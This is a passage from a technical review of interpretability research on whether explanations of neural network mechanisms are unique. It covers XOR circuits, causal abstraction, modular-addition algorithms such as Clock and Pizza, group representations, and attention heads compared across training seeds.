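| Locations for these two algorithms | 159, with several for each |

Altogether that makes 45,702 explanations of six hidden neurons, most of them incompatible with one another.

A second XOR network of the same size, for which the researchers published individual readings, shows where the numbers come from. One of its neurons has three levels of output, and the gate it seems to compute depends on where the cut-off goes:

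| Inputs | Activation | Cut-off at −0.003 | Cut-off at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | high | 1 | 1 |
| 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | middle | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | low | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | "not both" | "neither" |

Both readings fit everything the neuron does. We could also say the neuron counts how many inputs are 1, which fits all three levels, but the study allowed only yes-or-no steps.

More readings are possible when some combinations of gate outputs never occur. If "neither" is true then "not both" is also true, so a later neuron that receives these two gates never receives a true "neither" with a false "not both". One such neuron could be read either as an OR of the two gates or as a copy of "not both", because these differ only in the missing case.

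The raw counts exaggerate the variety. This second network had 59 perfect circuits, with 114,230 readings in total. All 24 readings of one circuit start from the same two gates, "not both" and "neither". They differ in which neuron computes which gate and in how they describe the later neurons. Of 56 formulas for XOR, four matched the network under intervention, but two of these are the same calculation with 0 and 1 swapped in the intermediate steps, and the other two add a redundant step. The disagreement about location is harder to dismiss, because anyone who wants to edit a step needs to know which neuron computes it. For one formula, the step "at least one input is 1" could be in either of two neurons.

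Méloux and colleagues also used a fairly weak test for the circuits. They required each of the 85 to give the right answers when run alone but did not test for circuit completeness, and some might have failed that test.

### Larger networks and more tasks

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of locations for matching algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. The figures for circuit readings are underestimates because the search covered only circuits that omitted more than 30% of the network's components. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

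Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three neurons per hidden layer to compute between one and six gates at once. They expected that networks computing more gates would use their neurons more efficiently and leave less room for alternative explanations. The number of explanations fell significantly up to four gates, then showed no clear change. This is mildly encouraging for language models, which perform many tasks, but results from networks with six hidden neurons can't be extrapolated that far.

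They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. Listing every circuit in it was impossible, so they searched only the last few layers, which had three neurons each, and found 3,209 valid circuits. Any of these can complete a working circuit from the earlier layers, so if the earlier layers contain one, the full network has at least 3,209.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

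The algorithm-first test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if interventions on the algorithm's steps have the same effects as matching interventions on the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates the idea with a task that psychologists have given to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to judge whether they show the same relation. The answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. A natural algorithm checks each pair for a match, then compares the two results.

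Now take a small network whose inputs *x*₁ to *x*₄ are each 0 or 1. Two of its neurons compute ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Their outputs are equal only when *x*₁ = *x*₂, so together they could be the step that checks the first pair. An interchange intervention tests this:

1. Choose a base input, such as (1, 1, 0, 0). Both pairs match, so the answer is yes.
2. Choose a source input whose first pair differs, such as (1, 0, 0, 0). On this input the two neurons output 1 and 0.
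3. Run the base input again with the two neurons held at 1 and 0. In the algorithm, the same swap changes the first check to "different", so the network should now answer no.
4. Repeat with other pairs of inputs. The share of runs in which the network and the algorithm agree is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

The steps of an algorithm rarely match separate groups of neurons in a trained network. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that learned the task, in which researchers could match the steps only after rotating the layer's coordinates, so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of neurons. An *alignment map* is the function that converts activations to the new coordinates. It has to be reversible because the researcher swaps some of the new coordinates and then converts the result back into activations. Researchers usually train the map with distributed alignment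 search, which adjusts it until the swaps have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

The answer then depends on which maps are allowed. Suppose a circuit checks the first pair and separately computes the final answer directly, with no part that checks the second pair. We can still work out the second pair's result from the other two values, since the second pair must match if the first pair matches and the final answer is yes. If a map is allowed to recode the circuit's values in this way, the circuit counts as implementing the three-step algorithm. Geiger and colleagues use this example to ask whether it should. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related point that even exact agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each of the algorithm's variables.

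### Maps that can match anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes uninformative if the map can be any reversible function, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves the task. The proof depends on conditions that real networks seem to meet approximately. The main ones are that different inputs always produce different activations in a layer, and that some activation in that layer can produce each possible answer. The proof also assumes that the inputs can be listed one by one and that the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.

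These conditions allow the map to do the algorithm's work itself, like a lookup table. Each activation identifies the input that caused it, so the map can assign it the values the algorithm's steps would have on that input. After a swap, the map can convert the new values into an activation that produces the algorithm's new answer.

Experiments show that maps like this can be learned. Sutter and colleagues trained flexible maps, themselves neural networks, on the task of comparing two pairs. With rotations and similar linear maps, the match became much worse in the network's third layer, as earlier researchers had found. With flexible maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer for the same two algorithms, so it no longer indicated where the steps took place. The most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

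They then studied indirect object identification, the task of completing "John gave a drink to" with "Mary", in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The algorithm they tested picks a name based on which of two orders the names come in. Flexible maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map scored close to 100% throughout training, although the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000.

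The maps had low accuracy when the researchers tested them on names not used in training, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised how to handle particular names. Testing on new names is therefore a practical way to catch some empty matches, although the theorem does not cover new inputs.

### What a linear map assumes

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear maps, usually rotations. This assumes that networks store the relevant information along directions in activation space. If a network stores a variable in some other way, a linear map may miss it, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the algorithm.

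The evidence for the assumption is mixed. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences clearly use non-linear codes, but Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had found a causal variable stored non-linearly in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues found that accuracy with linear maps rose roughly as the model's own ability did, as we would expect if those maps tracked something the model had learned. They considered this suggestive but could not justify it formally. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

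Linear maps can also produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens when a map joins two unrelated directions. Suppose one direction in a language model encodes whether the subject of a sentence is a man (−3) or a woman (+3), but has no effect on the verb. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular (negative) or plural (positive). "The man" and "the woman" are both singular, so their activations along these two directions are (−3, −1) and (3, −1).

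We can also rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate measures the sum of the two values and the other their difference. We then put the sum from "the woman" into the run on "the man". The sum rises from −4 to 2 and the difference stays at −2, so the activation becomes (0, 2) and the verb turns plural. The swap has created a connection that the model doesn't have, which makes it look as if the model uses gender to choose the verb's number.

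Sutter and colleagues found such a feature in a case where the hypothesis was plausible. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and other researchers had proposed that it uses a "carry the one" variable. If so, copying that variable's value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find the variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions that gave the researchers strong control over the answer, including on held-out problems. Yet within these dimensions, the direction that separated problems with a carry from those without was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer, much like gender and number in the example above. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, so the model hardly needs them for addition. Other parts of the model might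 have compensated for the loss, as the researchers acknowledge and as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small. But the researchers could use the same carry signal to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which has nothing to do with carrying.

### When the search gives a different answer

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so researchers rely on search methods, and a search can return different circuits from the same network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) tested EAP-IG, a common method for finding circuits. It scores each connection by estimating how much the output would change if the connection's activation came from a corrupted input, then builds a circuit from the connections with high scores. They ran it on three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, varying the examples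 while keeping each model fixed.

They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared connections divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 14 have an overlap of 14 ÷ 26, or 0.54.

| How the examples changed | Average overlap | Answers that differ from the full model's |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled from the original set, with repeats | 0.561 | 44% |
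| Newly generated | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

Surprisingly, resampling the old examples reduced the overlap between circuits more than generating new ones did, possibly because a resampled set repeats some examples and omits about a third of the originals, so it contains less information. If EAP-IG circuits from two separately trained models overlapped by 0.56, the search alone could account for the difference.

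The circuits found also depended on the method's settings. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on one of the Llama models, using a task that asks for a year later than a given one. Six configurations gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% or 20% of answers, but the overlap of these circuits with a typical circuit from the set ranged from 0.086 to 1.

This is weaker evidence against a single correct explanation than the XOR results, because all 85 XOR circuits were perfect, whereas many of these were poor. Poor approximations can differ even if there is only one right answer. On indirect object identification, every configuration gave a circuit that disagreed with the Llama model on at least 69% of answers. The results for GPT-2 small are more suggestive because its circuits matched the model better and their overlaps fell into separate clusters, as if the search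 were settling on a few different solutions. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit varies under resampling, and perhaps describe a distribution of circuits instead of a single one.

### Stable circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to remove most of this variation. Their procedure can be added to any search method:

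1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with a fixed probability, such as 60%.
2. Run the search on what is left, and repeat the whole process 1,000 times.
3. Keep a component if the search almost always includes it (in more than 95% of runs, say), and rule it out if the search almost always excludes it.
4. Leave undecided components out of the circuit.

With 99.9% confidence, the decisions about the remaining components would stay the same after any *r* additions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset. Here *r* is log(1.5 − *τ*) ÷ log *p*, rounded down, where *τ* is the required share of runs and *p* is the probability that a run leaves out a given example. With *τ* = 0.95 and *p* = 0.6, the guarantee covers one change. In some language tasks it covers 50 or more, but *p* is then 0.99, so each run uses only about one of the 100 prompts.

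Anani and colleagues repeated the procedure 40 times on an image classifier, with new random deletions each time, and the circuits had an average overlap of 0.973. They never retrained the classifier, so this figure measures how consistent the procedure's results are on one network. We would expect a high value from an average over 1,000 runs.

A stable result can still be one of several valid ones. If a network has two copies of a mechanism and the search always gives the first a slightly higher score, the procedure may certify the first copy every time, even though the second works just as well. If the search picks each copy about half the time, the procedure leaves both out. The outcome also depends on the search method. The researchers used three ways of scoring neurons in the same classifier, and the most accurate certified circuits retained 34%, 50% and 59% of the neurons on average.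 These sizes show that the methods certified different circuits, though each was stable under its own method.

The accuracy results also need careful interpretation, because the procedure finds a circuit for each category of image and the researchers test each circuit only on images from its own category. A "crocodile" circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. On photographs chosen because they fool image classifiers, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full network 7%, so the circuits do not reproduce what the network does with those photographs. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete or definitive accounts.

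### Accepting several explanations, or asking for more

If several explanations pass, we could accept them all. Méloux and colleagues point out that for many purposes an explanation only has to predict the network's behavior and help people control it. Similarly, physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different quantities but make identical predictions. In an earlier dispute about misleading results from distributed alignment search, defenders of the method also argued that its explanations remained useful for prediction and control.

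Different explanations of a network are interchangeable only if they give the same answer about whatever we want to predict. Explanations that place a step in different neurons may predict the same output for every ordinary input but different outputs when someone removes one of those neurons. The choice between explanations matters a great deal to someone who wants to disable a behaviour, because they need to know about every copy of the mechanism.

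Geiger and colleagues would choose an alignment map by how well it predicts and generalises. This criterion would count against the flexible maps that failed on new names, but it would not by itself exclude the carry feature, which worked on held-out problems. The evidence against that feature came from other checks, such as measuring the angle between its two directions and the effect of removing them.

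Others want stricter tests. Méloux and colleagues report that preferring the smallest circuit did not single out one explanation in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different account. They suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to justify whatever it omits, or combining several kinds of test. They also accept that it may be impossible to find a unique explanation.

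Requiring an explanation to account for every component would settle most disputes over which circuit is correct, because almost nothing smaller than the full network would qualify. Researchers would still have to choose how to describe what each component computes. For example, the XOR neuron with three levels of output can be described as computing "not both" or "neither" if the explanation may use only yes-or-no steps, and a count if it may use numbers.

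## Small networks trained many times on the same arithmetic

Researchers need a simple task to compare the algorithms of separately trained networks, because they have to work out what each network does. The standard choice has become modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed modulus, *p*, as hours do on a clock. For example, 10 + 3 = 1 when *p* = 12. The whole task is a table of *p*² sums, and its mathematics is understood well enough for researchers to write down possible algorithms and check which one matches a network.

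### Adding angles on a clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and set it out in three steps:

1. Turn each number into an angle. The number *a* becomes the point (cos *wa*, sin *wa*) on a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/*p*. The whole number *k* is the *frequency*, or how many times the numbers wind round the circle before they start again.
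2. Add the two angles, using cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and the matching formula for the sine.
3. Give every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the correct sum.

An example is 10 + 3 on an ordinary clock face, where *k* = 1 and each hour is 30°. 10 is at 300°, or the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, or (0, 1). The formulas in step 2 give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of 0.5, which is the point at 30°. The answer 1 is also at 30°, so it scores cos 0° = 1. The answers 0 and 2 are 30° away and score 0.87, and 7 is directly opposite and scores −1.

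The right answer scores only 0.13 more than the best wrong answers, and with a modulus of 113 the lead would be about 0.0015. Adding a second frequency widens the lead. With *k* = 5, each hour becomes 150°, so 0 and 2 score −0.87 while the right answer still scores 1. Adding the two sets of scores gives the right answer 2 and the best wrong answers 1. Nanda and colleagues found between three and eight frequencies in their networks.

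### The Pizza algorithm

Step 2 of the Clock multiplies numbers that depend on *a* by numbers that depend on *b*. An attention layer can do this, because it multiplies what it reads by weights that also depend on the input. Zhong and colleagues asked what happens when attention is fixed so that every position gets the same weight. The layer can then only add the two points together, which amounts to finding the point halfway between them. By the standard formulas for sums of sines and cosines, the midpoint is

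cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2) × (cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2)).

The first factor is a single number that stretches or shrinks the result, and flips it to the opposite side of the circle when negative. The second factor points in the direction of half the total angle. All pairs with the same sum therefore have midpoints on one line through the centre. The area closest to each line looks like two opposite slices of a pizza, and the network has to compute which pair of slices contains the midpoint.

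To do so it must double the angle, which also removes the flip, since opposite directions become the same direction when doubled. Absolute values are enough for this, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t*, and a network can build an absolute value from two ReLU neurons: |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The final score for *c* is approximately

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

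This is the Clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. On the clock face with *k* = 1:

| Sum | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 9 + 3 = 0 | 1 | 0 |

The numbers 9 and 3 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. A network can avoid this by using other frequencies. With *k* = 2, for instance, 9 and 3 fall on the same point.

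Zhong and colleagues tested for this pattern in networks trained to add modulo 59. They kept one circle of the input representation and removed the rest. In a network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. That network's accuracy was 32.8% overall and zero for some values of *a* − *b*. With three circles, it rose to 91.4%. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles. With one, its accuracy did not depend on *a* − *b*.

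### Which algorithm a network learns

Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with fixed attention in varying proportions to find out when each algorithm appears. One-layer networks whose inputs formed circles switched sharply from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks switched at a higher share. They suggest that extra width improves the linear layers more than it improves attention, so a wide network relies more on the linear layers. The algorithm can also change within one training run, since a Pizza-like pattern appeared early in the training of a Clock network and then faded.

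*The Clock and the Pizza* also states that a different initialisation can change the algorithm, but the evidence for this is thinner. Its main experiments drew a new attention setting for every run, and one set also drew a new width, so they do not isolate the effect of the seed. The closest test used very wide networks with ordinary attention and produced a Pizza "after several tries". The paper does not report what the other tries learned.

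Most of their networks fitted neither description neatly. Among one-layer networks with perfect accuracy on held-out sums, only 34% had circular inputs by their measure, and among networks with two to four layers the share was between 6% and 12%. Some of the other networks' inputs formed lines or looping curves when plotted.

### Groups and representations

Chughtai and colleagues extended the comparison to a family of tasks based on groups. A *group* is a set of operations in which combining any two gives another member of the set and every operation can be undone. One example is turning a clock hand by whole hours, where combining two turns is modular addition. Another is the six ways to rearrange three cups, where the result can depend on which rearrangement is done first. Below, *ab* means "do *b*, then *a*".

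A *representation* assigns a matrix to each operation so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined operation. For the cups, put a 1 in row *z*, column *y* if the cup in position *y* moves to position *z*, and a 0 otherwise. Let *b* swap the first two cups and *a* swap the last two. Then

| *a* | *b* | *ab* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 0 1 | 1 0 0 |

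and multiplying the first two matrices does give the third. In *ab*, the first cup ends up in position 3, the second in position 1 and the third in position 2.

Each candidate *c* scores one point for every cup that is back where it started after doing *ab* and then undoing *c*. This score is the matrix's *trace*, the sum of its diagonal entries. The right candidate undoes *ab* completely and scores 3. The three candidates that leave a pair of cups swapped score 1 each, and the other two score 0.

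These 3 × 3 matrices break down into a part that never changes and a set of 2 × 2 matrices that rotate and reflect a triangle. A representation that does not break down any further is *irreducible*. The cups have three irreducible representations: the triangle matrices, a trivial one that assigns 1 to every shuffle, and the *sign*, which is 1 for an even number of swaps and −1 for an odd number. The sign alone can't solve the task, because two wrong answers have the same sign as the right one and tie with it.

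Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve these tasks by storing the matrices for *a* and *b*, multiplying them, and computing the trace for every candidate answer *c*. The Clock is a special case in which each frequency is an irreducible representation by 2 × 2 rotation matrices and the trace is 2cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

### Same method, different representations

They first analyzed one network trained to combine the 120 rearrangements of five objects. This group has six irreducible representations besides the trivial one, but the network's scores used only the sign representation and the four-dimensional standard representation, which corresponds to the triangle matrices for three cups. Together, these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest did not affect the loss. Of the 128 neurons, 119 were used for the standard representation, 7 were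 used for the sign, and 2 never fired.

The product *ab* explained only 11% of the variation in the activity of the "standard" neurons. Most of the rest came from terms that depended on *a* or *b* alone, which the algorithm doesn't use. When the researchers removed those terms, the loss stayed the same. When they instead removed the standard representation's product terms, the loss rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing. So the algorithm accounts for nearly all of the performance but only a small share of the neurons' activity.

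They then trained the same design from 50 seeds. Most networks learned two representations, typically the sign and the standard, but some learned more. A second four-dimensional representation and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. They also trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination. All of these networks appeared to use the general method, but the representations they used varied with the seed. Transformers consistently learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

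This is the evidence behind Chughtai and colleagues' distinction between weak and strong universality. For these tasks, the group's irreducible representations form something like Olah and colleagues' periodic table of features, and mathematicians can list them before anyone trains a network. But we can't tell from this list which representations a particular network will learn.

### Matrices or cosets

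*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes a different mechanism, based on *cosets*, in the same kind of network trained on the same kind of task. A coset is the set of rearrangements produced by following each member of a smaller group inside the main one with the same extra rearrangement. For example, if the smaller group consists of the rearrangements that leave the first cup in place, one coset consists of all the rearrangements that move the first cup to position 2.

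A network can combine rearrangements using only cosets. If *b* moves a cup from position 1 to position 2, and *a* moves whatever is in position 2 to position 3, then *ab* moves the cup from 1 to 3. A neuron only has to detect which cosets *a* and *b* belong to and add to the score of every answer in the matching coset. A few such coset matches together leave only one possible answer. On this account, no neuron needs to multiply general matrices.

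The two accounts overlap more than some later researchers implied when they took the coset findings as a refutation of Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm. In the cup matrices above, the entry in row 2, column 1 is 1 exactly when the rearrangement moves the first cup to position 2, so each entry is a test for membership of a coset. Apart from a constant, the weights of a network built entirely from such tests would fit the standard representation very well. The even rearrangements and the odd ones are cosets too, and a test that tells them apart fits the sign representation. Measuring how much each representation explains therefore can't settle the dispute, but the behaviour of individual neurons can, since a neuron that detects a coset should respond equally to all its members. The coset findings count against the claim about how the neurons combine *a* and *b*, but they don't affect the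 finding that networks differ in their representations.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2025) argued in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* that the two accounts had each missed part of the structure, and offered a fuller description that covers them both. They tested this description by converting it into compact proofs, which guarantee a minimum accuracy for a trained network and take less computation than running it on every input. This worked for a large fraction of their networks, but not all.

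### One abstract algorithm for modular addition

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that the disagreement between Clocks and Pizzas also disappears at the right level of description. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a sum into smaller ones. Since 12 = 3 × 4, we can find 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock from its remainders after division by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The numbers on the clock with remainder 1 after division by 3 are 1, 4, 7 and 10, and those with remainder 1 after division by 4 are 1, 5 and 9. Only 1 is in both sets, so it is the answer.

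These sets are also cosets, and a neuron can detect them with a cosine wave. A cosine with frequency 4 has the same value at 1, 4, 7 and 10, and one with frequency 3 has the same value at 1, 5 and 9.

If the modulus is prime, no such division exists, but waves still group the numbers approximately. With a modulus of 59 and a frequency of 20, moving from 0 to 3 turns the angle by 60/59 of a full circle, almost back to the start. The wave is therefore nearly as high at 3 (0.99) as at 0 (1), but much lower at 1 (−0.53). A neuron with this wave responds strongly to 0, 3, 6 and so on, and to 56, 53 and so on in the other direction. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an *approximate coset*. In their abstract algorithm, a network uses a few frequencies. Neurons at each frequency respond to approximate cosets that contain the answer, and the network adds up their outputs. A wrong answer may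 score high at one frequency but rarely does at all of them.

If the frequencies are chosen at random and contribute equally, the number needed for the right answer to score comfortably above all others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus *p*. With about ln *p* frequencies (four for a modulus of 59), the calculation gives a roughly even chance that the right answer leads by at least 15% of the maximum score.

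The evidence covers many more networks than earlier studies. McCracken and colleagues plotted one first-layer neuron each from Zhong and colleagues' original Clock and Pizza networks and from a network without attention. After they rescaled the waves to a common frequency, the three neurons looked alike. They also trained networks with one to four layers, using ten seeds for every combination of learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), and replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves. In a large share of the settings, all ten networks kept perfect accuracy. Later layers of transformers needed an extra term that depends on *a* + *b*, so first-layer neurons resemble one another more closely than later ones do.

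Two other results support the comparison with the remainder theorem. The number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically as the modulus rose into the thousands. When the modulus was 66, which has several factors, networks of every type favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

McCracken and colleagues also offer an explanation for the looping curves. The plot shows a circle when both axes have waves of the same frequency, and a loop when the frequencies differ. This accounts for some of the strange pictures, but it can't by itself explain the low share of circular networks, because Zhong and colleagues' measure checks each axis separately for a single frequency. A network with pure waves would pass however they were paired.

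The same waves can appear in other tasks. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a model trained on compositional arithmetic had a neuron that almost perfectly matched the theoretical wave for modular addition with frequency 11. This is one neuron in one model, so it shows only that the solution can recur elsewhere.

### Predicting the choice of features

Chughtai and colleagues called the choice of representations somewhat arbitrary but wondered whether the initial weights might determine it. In 2026, several theoretical papers derived which features particular networks will learn.

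He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied two-layer networks without attention. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights start out random, and each set can be written as a mixture of waves of every frequency. Each wave has a size and a *phase*, which is the position of its peak. The outgoing phase should end up at twice the incoming phase. He and colleagues proved that, when the initial weights are small, the frequencies within a neuron grow independently, and that a frequency grows faster the larger its waves are and the closer their phases are to this relation. One frequency soon becomes so much larger than the others that they are negligible. Which frequency this is looks random but depends on the initial weights, so in principle we could predict it for each neuron before training. The proof assumes neurons that square their input,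 but ReLU networks ended up with the same pattern of waves.

With 512 neurons and a modulus of 23, the network had neurons at all 11 possible frequencies, with phases spread evenly at each one. He et al. report that this happens whenever such a network is wide enough and trained properly. Something close to strong universality holds in this setting, because a new seed changes which neuron gets which frequency, but every frequency still appears.

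They also worked out that if such a network's neurons square their inputs, its score has a peak at the right answer and two false peaks, half as high, at 2*a* and 2*b*. For 10 + 3 modulo 23, the true peak is at 13 and the false peaks are at 20 and 6. The false peaks come from the same kind of factor that weakens the Pizza's score when *a* and *b* are far apart. Training makes the scores large enough for the true peak to outweigh the false ones.

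*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) then extended the analysis to every finite group. Under similar simplifications, each neuron settles on one irreducible representation with probability 1. Where the order of operations doesn't matter, as in modular addition, every non-trivial representation is equally likely. For other groups, a neuron learns only a rank-one part of the representation's matrix, which amounts to one number read from the matrix along a particular pair of directions. A single entry of the cup matrices is a number of this kind, so a neuron that detects a coset fits the theorem, but the theorem also allows neurons that mix several entries. This is another reason to doubt that the coset and representation explanations conflict.

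The order of learning is the subject of Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Group Composition*. Their networks combine a sequence of *m* operations instead of just two. When the initial weights are vanishingly small, a two-layer network learns one representation at a time, and the next is always the remaining one with the highest value of

*s*^(*m*+1) ÷ (*Cn*)^((*m*−1)/2).

Here *n* is the number of rows in the representation's matrices, *s* measures how strongly the representation is present in the way the inputs are encoded, and *C* is 1 if the matrices can be written with real numbers and 2 otherwise. With the most common encoding, which gives every operation its own input, *s* is the same for all representations, so those with smaller matrices come first. For the rearrangements of five objects, the formula gives:

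| Representation | Rows | Combining 2 operations | Combining 5 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard, and one other | 4 | 0.50 | 0.063 |
| Two others | 5 | 0.45 | 0.040 |
| One other | 6 | 0.41 | 0.028 |

This fits several of Chughtai and colleagues' results. Their networks consistently learned the sign representation first and never learned the six-dimensional one. The researchers found no strict order by size among the rest, and for two operations the formula gives those representations very close scores. But the formula scores the two four-dimensional representations equally, so it can't explain why the networks favored the standard one.

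Modular addition with a prime modulus and the same encoding favours no frequency over the others. This is consistent with the result that the initial weights determine which frequency dominates in each neuron. If the encoding favours some frequencies, the data should determine their order and the seed should matter much less.

Marchetti and colleagues describe their result as a form of strong universality, but it concerns the order in which features appear. Their idealised network, if wide enough, eventually learns every representation present in the encoding. Networks that learn only two of the six representations can still differ in which two they learn. The theory also assumes smooth polynomial neurons and training on all possible sequences at once.

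Theories of this kind usually start by rewriting the weights as waves or representations, which assumes these are the right terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) instead starts from statistics of the training data and derives from them why particular frequencies come to dominate in a two-layer network.

### Whether the agreement was found or defined

Any two algorithms match if they are described vaguely enough. For example, "the network adds modulo 59" is true of every network in these comparisons, partly because Zhong and colleagues discarded runs that did not reach perfect accuracy. A claim of universality is informative only if a network could succeed at the task without fitting the claim.

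Part of McCracken and colleagues' claim fails this test. They prove that neurons with wave-shaped inputs activate on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that any such wave satisfies the theorem and that the proof is simple because the definition is powerful. The definition doesn't limit how many numbers an approximate coset may contain. Once we know that the neurons' inputs are wave-shaped, calling their active regions approximate cosets adds a comparison with the remainder theorem but no new fact about the network.

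On the other hand, experiments could have shown that the neurons were not waves. They could also have contradicted the slow growth in the number of frequencies and the preference for exact cosets. The slow growth does have an exception, because networks with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number learn about *p*/2 frequencies, far more than the logarithm of *p*. The number drops when researchers add layers or let the network learn its own encoding of the inputs, and McCracken and colleagues write that they don't know why. They also conjecture that approximate cosets will unify the solutions for all groups, but they trained networks only on modular addition and relied on work by Stander and colleagues for rearrangements.

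The same question applies to Chughtai and colleagues' method, because any set of weights can be written as a mixture of a group's representations. Their result is informative because only two of the six representations explained nearly everything in the network they analyzed.

The abstract description also leaves out differences that affect how a network behaves after it is edited. Zhong and colleagues' Clock and Pizza networks both add correctly, and both count as examples of McCracken and colleagues' algorithm. But when an edit leaves only one circle, the Pizza network fails completely at certain distances between *a* and *b*, and the Clock network does not. A researcher therefore needs to know which of the two networks they have to predict which sums will go wrong after such an edit.

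## Language models retrained from different seeds

Nobody can list the candidate algorithms for a whole language model, as researchers could for modular addition. Comparisons across seeds usually start instead from a part that researchers have found in one model, such as an attention head, and look for its counterpart in the others. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five ways in which parts of two models might correspond:

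| Correspondence | Example of a claim about one type of head |
|---|---|
| Function | Every model has heads that do this job |
| Timing | They form after about 2 billion tokens of training |
| Position | They are in layer 3, or about halfway through the layers |
| Relations | They are in the layer after the heads that supply their information |
| Weight space | Their weights fall in the same region of the space of possible weights |

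Trott argues that only a shared function is strictly necessary for two parts to count as doing the same thing. Agreement in timing or position strengthens the case, while a mismatch shows which parts of an explanation depend on the training run.

### Heads that attend to the previous token

Trott tested timing and position on a very simple kind of head, which attends to the token just before the current one. The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small contains two of these. The test used nine seeds of the Pythia language models at each of four sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), with 16 checkpoints from each training run. At every checkpoint, Trott ran the model on sentences from ten English stories and gave each head the score

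*R* = [*A*(2, 1) + *A*(3, 2) + … + *A*(*n*, *n* − 1)] ÷ (*n* − 1),

where *n* is the number of tokens in the sentence and *A*(*i*, *i* − 1) is the share of its attention that token *i* gives to the token before it. A head that always attends to the previous token scores 1.

Previous-token heads developed at very similar times across seeds. Trott plotted the highest score in each model over the course of training, and the curves for two seeds of the same size had an average correlation of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed these heads slightly earlier and more steeply, and their best heads reached higher scores. The position of the heads varied more than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter models, the strongest ones were in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others.

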